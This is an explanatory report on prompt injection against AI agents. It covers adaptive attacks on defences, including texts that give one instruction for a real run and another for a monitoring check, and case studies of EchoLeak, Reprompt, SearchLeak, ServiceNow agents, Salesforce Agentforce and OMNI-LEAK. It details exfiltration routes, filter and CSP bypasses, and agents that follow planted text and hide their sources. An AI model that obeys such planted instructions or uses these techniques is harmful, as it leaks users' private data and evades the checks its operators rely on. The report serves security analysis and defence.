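| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
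| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Someone who saw only the fixed test would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed no defence. Where the search succeeded, it didn't need many tries. The median number of tries before the first success was 13 to 46 for Gemini and 38 to 110 for GPT-5 Mini.

Different attacks worked against each kind of defence. Spotlighting marks the outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Both are meant to keep the model on the user's task. One common way past them was to present the attacker's action as a step the task required, so that staying on task no longer helped. Against models trained on examples of past attacks, most of the successful texts imitated messages from the system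 itself.

Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are detectors that scan for suspicious text. After each try, the search used the detector's confidence score to move towards texts that looked like ordinary office notes. A stricter detector would catch more of these texts, but it would also block more legitimate messages. Protect AI had already cut the share of normal tasks that Gemini completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

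The defence MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a neutral one the second time, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. On a Llama model, the search beat MELON in 76 per cent of cases without a description of how it worked. With a description, the search found texts that gave one instruction for the real run and another for the check, and its success rate rose to 95 per cent.

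The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 29 scenarios in which they and the automatic search faced the same task, while the search beat 69 per cent of them. Most submissions failed, and in one challenge only 0.2 per cent of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked.

These attackers had advantages that an outsider may lack. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, the search had access to the agent's output, and nobody cut them off after repeated failures. Someone who writes to a help desk sees only the replies, and a hundred strange tickets might attract attention. But an attacker who knows which product a company uses may be able to practise with their own account and send the target only the text that worked. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that set the agent's plan before it reads any outside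 text, because in most of their scenarios the attack could not have succeeded against them. The split agent that withstood Rahman and Kim's test works on a similar principle.

One defence is to collect successful attacks and train the model on them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH tried this with two automatic attack tools, which produced 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks. After training on the larger collection, a small model still failed against new attacks in up to 19 of 40 difficult test cases, compared with 11 after training on the smaller one.

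The researchers say each tool kept rewording a few tricks, so the model learned little more from thousands of successful attacks than from the first few. They then rewarded an attack tool for finding new techniques and trained models on the results. Standard attacks on these models worked less than 0.5 per cent of the time. Attackers who rewrote their text around 250 times still succeeded in up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult cases.

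### Developers' results by number of attempts

AI developers report injection tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. A few give success rates for different numbers of attempts, which can be compared with the formula. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. All the Claude rows except Opus 4.6 use a test from the security company Gray Swan.

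| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula for independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, five checksum wordings | 52% | 96% after 3 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

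The formula underestimates the success rate for GPT-4o and overestimates it for every Claude model. The likely reason is that test cases differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed on one case in ten and none succeed on the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 5 per cent. The formula predicts a rate of over 99 per cent after a hundred attempts, but the true rate can't exceed 10 per cent. A low success rate on one attempt therefore doesn't guarantee that a persistent attacker will eventually succeed, or that the agent is safe, as the 63 per cent for Opus 4.5 shows.

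The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. The Opus 4.6 row is for an agent using a graphical interface without Anthropic's additional safeguards. With them, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without those safeguards. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports a coding test in which Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool succeeded on 7.03 per cent of single attempts, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards. The model's figure in the table is only 0.5 per cent, so the kind of attack matters too.

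Newer models have improved much. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all the company's injection tests, but also that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

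OpenAI's latest result is harder to compare. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) also reports a score of 99.99 per cent for direct injection. If the remaining 2.87 per cent for indirect injection were the chance of success on each attempt, an attacker making fifteen independent attempts would have a 35 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The Claude results suggest that the real chance would be lower, but a single score isn't enough to confirm this.

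Gray Swan has since published its own comparison of models, which gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* puts that chance at 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with the Claude models close behind, and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which companies can download and run themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter warns that attackers have begun to use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, so a good score may not last.

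A test with many repetitions can still miss an attack that nobody thought to include. Anthropic commissioned a test of an automatic safety check in Claude Code, its programming agent (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*). The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attack. Ten runs of the same scenario show how consistently the agent resists it, but they reveal little about scenarios outside the set.

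The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a website for the purpose and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of trials. He arranged the site's files so that the agent ran one while working out for itself how to read them. The site contained no instruction to do anything harmful.

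## An email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Rehberger's website could only affect agents that visited it, but an attacker who uses email can choose the target. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could email someone who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and make the assistant leak private information when that person later asked it a question. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the researchers told Microsoft at the time and published the details only after Microsoft had dealt with the problem. They named the attack EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

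According to *EchoLeak*, an academic study of the case (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. Copilot could do less than the router company's help-desk agent. It searched an employee's email, files and chats and wrote answers from what it found, but it could not send email. Only employees could log in and talk to it, but outsiders could email an employee, and Copilot searched those emails too.

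### From the mailbox to the attacker's server

Itay Ravia of Aim Security, which discovered the vulnerability, describes it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025). Ravia explains that Copilot used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for material relevant to a question and adds it to the model's context.

Suppose an employee spends the morning asking Copilot about a planned acquisition, then asks in the same chat how parental leave works. The search returns the company's leave policy and part of a stranger's email presented as a guide to leave. Both are added to the context, which already contains the employee's question and the earlier conversation about the acquisition. The email text includes instructions to put the most sensitive information in the context into the web address of an image. The model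 follows them and includes the image in its answer.

When the employee's browser displays the answer, it tries to load the image without a click. To do this, it sends the image's address to a server, including any data in that address. The attacker can read the data in the server's log without supplying a picture. The employee may notice only what looks like a broken image.

For this to work, Copilot's search has to find the email. Ravia's team assumed that it worked like many other search systems, which turn each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding and return the passages closest to the question. A short email on one subject would come up only for questions close to that subject. The researchers instead sent one long email with sections on many staff matters and repeated the instructions in each. Search software usually cuts long documents into pieces, so each section could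 match a different question.

They had also considered altering characters in copies of the text, so that the search would score the copies differently but the model would interpret them the same way. With one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. That was lower than the score for two phrases on unrelated subjects. But Microsoft doesn't publish the details of Copilot's search, so the team couldn't tailor the copies to it, and the sections on staff matters were enough.

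Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

Aim called the attack zero-click because the victim didn't have to click or approve anything. It still depended on the victim asking Copilot a question that brought up the email, so Reddy and Gujral assume a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally. They also say the email made Copilot open internal files. Ravia makes the narrower claim that the attack could leak whatever was in the context, including the chat history, documents fetched for the user, and names loaded in advance. How much an attacker got would therefore have depended on what the victim had been working on.

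### Why the safeguards failed

Microsoft used a classifier, a model trained to recognise planted instructions, to block them before they reached Copilot's main model. This relied on such instructions looking different from ordinary mail. Ravia's team wrote the email as if all its instructions were for the human recipient, and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Business email often asks the recipient to do something, so the classifier had little basis for telling this email apart. Ravia adds that there are few good collections of real planted instructions to train a classifier on.

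The next safeguard was a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the user saw them. Copilot wrote its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for links, images and formatting. The filter looked for the most common form of link, in which the address directly follows the link's text, but Markdown also allows the address to appear elsewhere, under a label. The filter missed this second form, and the chat page still turned it into a working link.

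At this stage the attack still needed the user to click a link. The filter had the same gap for images, which browsers load automatically, so replacing the link with an image removed the need for a click.

The browser then blocked the image. Microsoft's page had a content security policy, a list of the addresses from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server wasn't on it. However, some of the approved addresses belonged to Microsoft services that fetch other web content on request, so a request to one of them could lead to a request to an address that wasn't on the list.

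The researchers first found such a service in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in the chat program Teams that required no invitation. The browser followed its rule and requested the image from Teams, which then requested it from the attacker's server, using the address that contained the data.

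Copilot would normally have listed the email among its sources, which might have alerted the employee. In the email, the attacker told the recipient not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the list. As a safeguard, the list relied on the same model that had just followed the attacker's instructions. A list taken directly from the search software, which had supplied the documents to the model, could have included the email whatever the model wrote.

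### The severity score and the fix

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to the record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft judged that the harm could spread beyond the vulnerable component and include some tampering with data.

Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia believes no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack.

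The study mentions changes that strip images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. It also mentions reports of an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. In July, Microsoft (2025) described its defences as several layers, one of which uses fixed rules to block known ways of sending data out. These rules don't depend on the model's judgement, but they can only block routes that someone already knows about. Microsoft now advises developers to expect some indirect injections to succeed.

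Nobody has reported evidence of malicious use. Ravia knew of no affected customers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said attackers had not exploited the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. This evidence comes mainly from Microsoft itself, but the company was probably better placed than its customers to look for the requests because they passed through its own Teams service.

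EchoLeak was not the first leak of this type. In a post on the day the details came out, Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia claims a more limited first, writing that earlier attacks either needed the user to direct a chatbot to malicious material or tightly limited what could leak.

Attackers still commonly use links and images to get data out. Willison has tagged 45 of his blog posts as covering attacks that steal data through chatbots. One from 2026 describes a hole that Ayush Paul found in Claude's web-fetching tool, which Anthropic had designed to prevent such leaks.

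### What "LLM scope violation" means

Aim calls the central step in EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation". Ravia defines this as instructions from an untrusted source making a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He thinks an email from outside a company should have no influence over information from inside it. He compares the model to a Unix setuid program, which runs with its owner's permissions no matter who starts it. A user with few permissions can exploit such a program to reach files they couldn't open themselves.

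This is a confused deputy, because Copilot uses its access to the acquisition plans for a stranger's benefit. "Confused deputy" is a broader term than "scope violation", and it also covers Hardy's compiler and an agent tricked into paying a refund by text in a ticket. A scope violation occurs only when outside text in a language model's context makes the model use inside data, so the refund wouldn't count if no private data were involved.

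The narrower term does point to a practical difference. Hardy's compiler had to send the operating system a request to write to the billing file, and the system could check that request. Copilot had already fetched the acquisition documents legitimately for the employee. The model then combined them with the email's instructions without requesting access to anything, so an ordinary permission check had nothing to examine. The remaining checks were on the answer and on the browser's request for the image.

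Ravia hopes the term will help engineers design defences. He compares it to "stack overflow", and thinks that having this name for one type of buffer overflow was important in developing a specific protection against it. His equivalent for language models would be software that detects when outside text directs the model to use data from elsewhere in the context.

Aim sells software of this kind, but the software would have the same problem as the help desk with its tickets. People also send legitimate emails asking for data from elsewhere, and a filter can't determine from the text whether the employee consents.

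### Instructions that arrived after the click

EchoLeak's email contained all the attacker's instructions, so an investigator who found it could have seen what the attacker was after. In *Reprompt* (2026), the data security company Varonis describes an attack it found in which the first instructions revealed much less. The attack affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, but not Microsoft 365 Copilot.

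The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site that contained the attacker's prompt. Many AI services let links include a question in this way. Copilot submitted the prompt in the victim's logged-in session as soon as the page opened. Unlike EchoLeak, the attack didn't need the victim to ask Copilot anything.

The researchers first tried to have Copilot open a web address containing the user's name, but its safeguards stopped them. Copilot usually wouldn't open an address without a good reason, so they made the address part of a small puzzle. Copilot might also remove sensitive data from the address, but it checked only the first request. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to keep Copilot fast. To get around the check, the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice. In a test with a made-up secret, Copilot removed the secret from the first request and sent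 it in the second.

The attacker's server then replied with a page containing the next instruction. Copilot followed it, sent the requested information and received another page. In the demonstration, the attacker used successive pages to request the user's local time, location, anything else Copilot had learned about them, and a summary of their last conversation. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the attack kept running after the user closed the chat.

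The server could base each question on the previous answer, much as SNOOP chose its menus, but it could ask directly and receive the answer in words. If an answer revealed the victim's industry, the next question could be about that industry. Someone who inspected the original link would see that Copilot was to contact a server and follow its instructions, but not what the server would ask for.

Varonis says that monitoring software on the user's computer couldn't catch the later instructions for the same reason. Microsoft could more easily catch them, since its own service fetched the pages. Varonis also says that an attacker could take any amount or type of data, but Copilot could only send what it had access to.

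Red Hot Cyber reports that Varonis informed Microsoft on 31 August 2025 and that Microsoft released a fix on 13 January 2026. ITdaily's *New Reprompt attack technique lets hackers abuse Microsoft Copilot sessions* says that nobody had identified any abuse.

### A similar link in the business version

In June 2026 Varonis reported in *SearchLeak* that a similar link worked on the search page of the business version of Copilot. The attacker's prompt has Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put the subject line of an email into the address of an image. Subject lines can be valuable because some services put security codes in them.

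EchoLeak could leak only what was already in Copilot's context, whereas SearchLeak let the attacker choose what to search for among everything the employee was allowed to open. Varonis says this could expose meeting notes and salary information, although its worked example takes only an email's title.

To keep images in Copilot's answers from loading, Microsoft's software marked each completed answer as plain text, so that the browser would show an image's code as characters. But the page displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, so the browser requested the image before the safeguard ran. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

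The browser still checked the image's address against the approved list, but the address belonged to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the list. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture, and Bing's servers then fetch the picture without being restricted by the browser's list. The attacker's server received Bing's request, with the email's title in the address. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, because an outsider gets a server to make a request the outsider chose.

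EchoLeak had used Teams in the same way. The approved addresses that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing's, so closing the route through Teams would not have been enough. Someone also had to check whether any other approved service would forward a request.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, says that Microsoft had already fixed the problem on its servers and customers did not need to do anything. It records no exploitation. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but gave it a score of only 6.5, partly because the victim had to click. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reports a score of 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database.

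### Which steps needed a software flaw

None of these attackers had to steal a password or run their own code on Microsoft's servers, but their attacks relied on more than a model following the wrong instructions.

| Step | EchoLeak | Reprompt | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's text reaches the model | Copilot's search includes outside email (product design) | A link submits a prompt (web weakness) | A link submits a prompt (web weakness) |
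| Private data goes into a web address | The model follows the email | The model follows the prompt and later pages | The model follows the prompt |
| The safeguards fail | The classifier misses the email (model error), and the link filter misses one notation (web weakness) | The data check covers only the first request (incomplete safeguard) | The image loads before the safeguard runs (web weakness) |
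| The data leaves | Teams passes on the request (web weakness) | Copilot opens the address (normal function) | Bing passes on the request (web weakness) |

The model's behaviour was essential in every case. Teams and Bing would fetch an address for anyone, but the address contained no secret until Copilot put one there. Varonis says that SearchLeak also needed both web flaws to get the data out.

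The link that submits a prompt seems only partly specific to AI, though Varonis treats it as the AI-specific part. The prompt arrived through the same channel as the user's own requests, so following it would have been reasonable even for a model that perfectly separated instructions from data. The fault was in the page that submitted the prompt, and an ordinary change would help, such as filling in the question and waiting for the user to press Enter. This step closely resembles cross-site request forgery, an old web weakness in which a link or page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Reprompt's later instructions, however, were indirect prompt injection, because they came from web pages that Copilot had fetched.

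Official records describe these attacks in terms used for older flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists EchoLeak as command injection, and Microsoft's advisory puts SearchLeak in the same category. The category covers programs that fail to neutralise special elements in a command. It fits the image code in SearchLeak reasonably well, but it is a poor description of the plain English that directed the model in EchoLeak, which had no special character to remove.

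Microsoft has since fixed yet another one-click leak from Copilot Personal, described in Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026). The researchers asked Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt automatically. In its refusals, Copilot mentioned an undocumented setting for doing this, along with the protections that had supposedly disabled it. The researchers put the setting in a link, and it worked.

The prompt in the link had Copilot read the user's connected Gmail account and open a web address to send out what it found, as in Reprompt. In a separate test, when the user asked for a summary, hidden text on a web page added instructions to Copilot's long-term memory, where they stayed until the user deleted them. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released fixes on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited them.

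"Without a software exploit" therefore accurately describes how the attackers got Copilot to select private data, but not EchoLeak or SearchLeak as a whole. Reprompt comes closer to fitting the phrase because its data left through a normal function, though the attack still needed the link and the incomplete check. The researchers needed web weaknesses in EchoLeak largely because Copilot couldn't send email and Microsoft had tried to block the other ways for data to leave. The router company's help-desk agent can email any address, so an attacker who got it to select a customer's record could receive the record by email without a flaw in Teams or Bing.

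## Tickets and forms that redirect business agents

In the Copilot cases, attackers could use only the functions of a single assistant. Many companies now run several agents on one business platform and let them pass work to each other, so text that reaches one agent may also trigger others.

In 2025, Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the security software company AppOmni, demonstrated this on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for support tickets and other internal requests. He deployed two of the ready-made agents that come with ServiceNow's AI product, Now Assist, in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One agent reads and summarises tickets about IT problems. The other can read, create and update tickets and similar records.

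He then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. In the description field of a new ticket, this user instructed any agent reading it to copy another ticket's description into this one, and to look for other agents if it couldn't do this alone. The user had no right to see that other ticket. When the administrator had the first agent process the new ticket, the agents followed the instructions. The ordinary user could then open his own ticket and read the other ticket's contents.

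Costello kept ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection on throughout. In other tests, he got agents to give a user the administrator role and, on a system with outgoing email, to email the contents of records. He doesn't give a success rate for any of these attacks.

### How the agents found each other

Two background components connect Now Assist agents. One manages the work and assigns tasks. The other, called the Orchestrator, searches for the most suitable agent when a task needs another one.

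The Orchestrator can find an agent only if three conditions are met, and Costello found that all three were met by default. The underlying model has to support discovery, and both available models did. The agents have to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically grouped agents that shared a chat channel. Each agent also has to be marked as discoverable, which ServiceNow did when a customer published it. An administrator who published two agents to one channel therefore connected them, perhaps without realising it.

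Neither these conditions nor the agents' permissions depend on who wrote the text that led to the request. Unless a customer configures them differently, the agents run with the permissions of the person who started the interaction. In the demonstration, the ordinary user's permissions covered filing the ticket and reading it afterwards, and the administrator's covered everything in between. ServiceNow's access rules worked correctly at every step. They stopped the ordinary user from opening the other ticket directly but let agents working for an administrator open it.

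The attack combined the powers of two agents. The summarising agent read the attacker's text but wasn't built to change records. The other agent could change records, though the administrator hadn't asked it to do anything with that ticket. A reviewer who checked each agent separately might have approved both, so reviewers need to apply Willison's three conditions for data theft to the whole team of agents. The third condition was easy to meet because the attacker needed only a ticket he could open, not an email or web request.

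The attack would have failed if the agents had had only the ticket author's permissions. But support work often involves records the author can't see, such as other people's reports of the same fault, and an agent limited in this way couldn't use them.

### Vulnerability or configuration choice

ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended, and updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello largely agrees about the facts. He writes that the attack depended entirely on settings that customers control, and he told The Hacker News (2025) that it "isn't a bug in the AI". But he was alarmed that the behaviour resulted from default settings.

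ServiceNow has a good case for its view. The demonstration revealed no faulty line of code, and agent discovery exists to let agents finish jobs they couldn't do alone. Besides the three defaults, the attack also needed the agents' tools to run without a person's approval, which Costello doesn't list as a default. He recommends requiring approval for tools that change records or send email. ServiceNow has a system-wide setting that can override that requirement, but it was off by default.

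On the other hand, customers didn't really choose a setting they didn't know about. Costello says most users, and even administrators, don't realise that the components connecting the agents exist. A customer who had left the injection protection on might also have assumed it was safe to let agents read tickets from anyone.

When a vendor calls a problem a configuration choice, each customer has to learn about it and change the settings, whereas Microsoft repaired EchoLeak for all its customers at once. Costello recommends that ServiceNow customers divide their agents into separate teams, each containing only the agents needed for one kind of task, but some customers will presumably never do this.

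Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. AppOmni (2025) launched a product on 19 November 2025 that monitors ServiceNow for such attacks, and ServiceNow has reason to avoid admitting a flaw. ServiceNow is right that its code worked as designed, but by setting the defaults it also chose the configuration for every customer who doesn't change them.

### A web form that reached Salesforce's customer records

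Costello's attacker needed an account that could file tickets, but attackers could reach Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, without any account. Many businesses keep their customer records in Salesforce, and its Web-to-Lead feature lets them put a contact form on their website. Whatever a visitor enters becomes a lead, a record of a possible customer, which an employee may later ask an agent to process.

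Three security companies planted instructions through this form between July 2025 and June 2026. The first was Noma Security, with an attack it called ForcedLeak. According to Dataconomy (2025), the researchers began by asking the agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered "Orange", which showed that it would respond to requests unrelated to sales.

Text planted in a sales lead got the agent to put data from other leads into the address of an image, much as in EchoLeak. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but it had let one of those domains expire (Willison, 2025). The researchers registered the domain and found the lead data in their server's logs.

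Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 and reports that Salesforce secured the expired domain again. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* dates Noma's report to 28 July 2025 and a further fix, called Trusted URLs, to 8 September. According to the security company PromptArmor, this fix removes any address not marked as trusted from an agent's answer before the answer appears in Salesforce's web application.

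Capsule Security published the next attack, PipeLeak, in April 2026. According to longform.social, a single form entry could get an agent to retrieve many sales leads and email them to an outsider. Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the email leak "configuration-specific", because customers could choose to require a person's approval. Capsule rejected that description.

This was close to ServiceNow's position, but Salesforce later went further. Claw Times reports that Salesforce said it had fixed the scenario and now required confirmation for agents' email actions by default. A safer default was therefore possible, although confirming emails takes up some of the time that automating them saves.

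OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes no event other than Capsule's discovery of the flaws, although it states that they were "exploited in practice". The entry's text is AI-generated.

### SalesBleed and DNS lookups

On 24 September 2026, Zenity Labs published SalesBleed, a third set of attacks through the form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the planted text made the agent look up company names and deal sizes. An attacker could have requested anything that the agent's search tool could reach. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) adds that the agent in Zenity's test environment could read both leads and accounts, which hold details of companies.

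Zenity got the data past Trusted URLs through DNS, the system computers use to find the numeric address behind a name such as example.com. When a computer looks up a new name ending in example.com, the query normally reaches a server chosen by the owner of that domain. If the first part of the name contains a customer's details, the owner can read them in the query, even if no page or image loads. A full name can have up to 253 characters, enough for a company's name and the size of its deal.

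The researchers found two ways to send data out without a click. One used an image in the agent's answer, and the other used the preview that the workplace chat program Slack creates for a link.

They also got the agent to post phishing messages in a company's internal Slack channels under Agentforce's name. Some of the agent's Slack actions posted messages without user confirmation and didn't show who was behind them. Employees might well trust a message from their company's agent more than an email from a stranger.

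Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June. Poireault says Salesforce resolved them on 18 August by fixing the Trusted URLs bypass. According to 三村, Zenity confirmed that fix on 19 August and, on 20 August, a change that identifies who is behind Slack posts, but it didn't confirm the full set of fixes, including the confirmation step for Slack posts, until 21 September. The phishing route therefore seems to have stayed partly open for another month. 三村 found no confirmed abuse in the public material.

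### Comparing the two vendors

| | ServiceNow | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Ticket from a user with few permissions | Public web form | Public web form | Public web form |
| Authority used | Permissions of the administrator running the agent | Agent's access to leads | Agent's access to leads | Agent's access to leads and accounts |
| Way out | The attacker's own ticket, or email in another test | Image from an expired approved domain | Email | DNS, through images and Slack previews |
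| Remedy | Updated documentation, with settings left to customers | Domain secured, untrusted addresses removed | Scenario fixed, confirmation required by default for email | Address check repaired, Slack posts attributed and confirmed |

Salesforce changed its product after each report, but the changes mainly blocked the route by which data left, as do most of the fixes Willison has collected. Each new team of researchers could therefore start from the same form and look for another way to get data out.

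How customers can limit the damage also depends on where an agent gets its authority. On ServiceNow, the possible damage depends on who runs the agent. Costello's attack would have failed if the employee running the agent couldn't open the other ticket, so a company can reduce the risk by not having administrators run agents on tickets from outsiders. In SalesBleed, the damage depended on the agent's own permissions, so a company could reduce it by giving an agent that handles leads no access to accounts.

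### OMNI-LEAK, a controlled test with cooperating agents

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a test system with three agents in *OMNI-LEAK* to measure how often such attacks succeed. A coordinating agent received the user's questions and passed work to one agent that searched a staff database and another that sent email.

The database had a public table and a private one containing made-up Social Security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only when the user had permission to see it. For anyone else, the table's existence was hidden from the agent, so an attacker would have gained nothing by questioning the system directly. Instead, the attacker planted text in a department-name field of the public table, where it stayed until someone with more permissions asked a question. The text told the database agent to fetch the numbers and have them emailed to the attacker.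 The coordinating agent would then pass the request to the email agent.

The researchers wrote ten such texts, each in two versions, one for an attacker who knew the layout of the database and one for an attacker who did not. They tested every version ten times with each combination of five ordinary questions and three database sizes, for 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a leak only if the right numbers went to the attacker's exact address.

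They also tested a system without the email agent, using planted instructions for the agents to copy the numbers into the public table. The table below gives the average number of questions per leak, so a lower number means more frequent leaks. Each range covers the three database sizes.

| Model | By email, layout known | By email, layout unknown | By copying, layout known | By copying, layout unknown |
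|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–13 | 4 | 8–13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 | 8–10 | 42–63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 | 3–4 | 24–62 |
| o4-mini | One leak in 1,500 runs | No leaks | 16–100 | 225–500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks | 9–12 | 78–500 |

Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked the numbers by email, and Naik and colleagues describe it as the one model that withstood the attack. But when the planted text told the agents to copy the numbers into the public table and the attacker knew the layout, Claude leaked them in about one run in ten. The researchers suspect that Anthropic had trained the model to recognise phishing, which would make it less likely to send data to an unfamiliar email address. Such training might not have helped much against Costello's ticket, which also moved the data from one record to another.

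Adding a coordinating agent had mixed effects. When the attacker didn't know the layout, GPT-4.1 copied out the numbers about once in 167 to 250 questions as a lone database agent, and once in 42 to 63 with a coordinating agent above it. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked slightly less often with a coordinating agent. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing each agent alone.

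The researchers also tested a mixed team, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the coordinating agent and GPT-4.1 mini as the two agents below it. This team leaked the numbers by email once in every 6 to 16 questions, while a team of only Claude agents never did. GPT-4.1 mini had reworded the planted instruction before passing it on, so the coordinating agent received no direct sign of an attack. A filter that checked only the messages between agents could miss the attack for the same reason.

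Swapping the two models made leaks much rarer, at most about one in 84 questions. So the agent that reads the outside text seems to need the most resistant model, though the researchers tested only this one pair.

Failed attacks often still caused wrong answers to ordinary questions. With the two larger databases, GPT-4.1 answered 92 to 98 per cent of these questions correctly without planted text, but only 62 to 65 per cent with it. An employee who kept getting strange answers about department names might check the record and find the text.

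Naik and colleagues warn that a rate of one leak in 500 questions could expose a company of 100 people within five days. That would require everyone to ask one question a day, have access to the private table and bring up the planted text every time. Even then, the chance of at least one leak in 500 independent questions would be 63 per cent. For the weaker models, a few dozen questions could be enough. The models date from 2025, but the attacks were fixed texts, and adaptive attacks have usually done better.

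All five ordinary questions were about departments, so the agent could answer them from the public table alone. It also had access to the private table because the user did. If separate code had checked each question before the agent read any records, and opened the private table only when the question required it, the agent would have had no Social Security numbers to send when it read the planted text.

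## Asking a support agent for someone else's account

In spring 2026, criminals took over thousands of Instagram accounts by opening a chat with the support agent of Meta, Instagram's owner, and asking it for access. They didn't hide text where an agent would read it while working for somebody else, as the attackers in the earlier tests did. The attacks on Copilot, ServiceNow and Salesforce were researchers' demonstrations, but this one had real victims, and Meta had to report it to state authorities.

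### A support agent for people who can't log in

Meta built the agent partly because its users had long struggled to recover stolen accounts. State attorneys general complained about this in the *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024), published by their national association, NAAG. New York's office alone received 73 complaints about takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019 and 783 in 2023.

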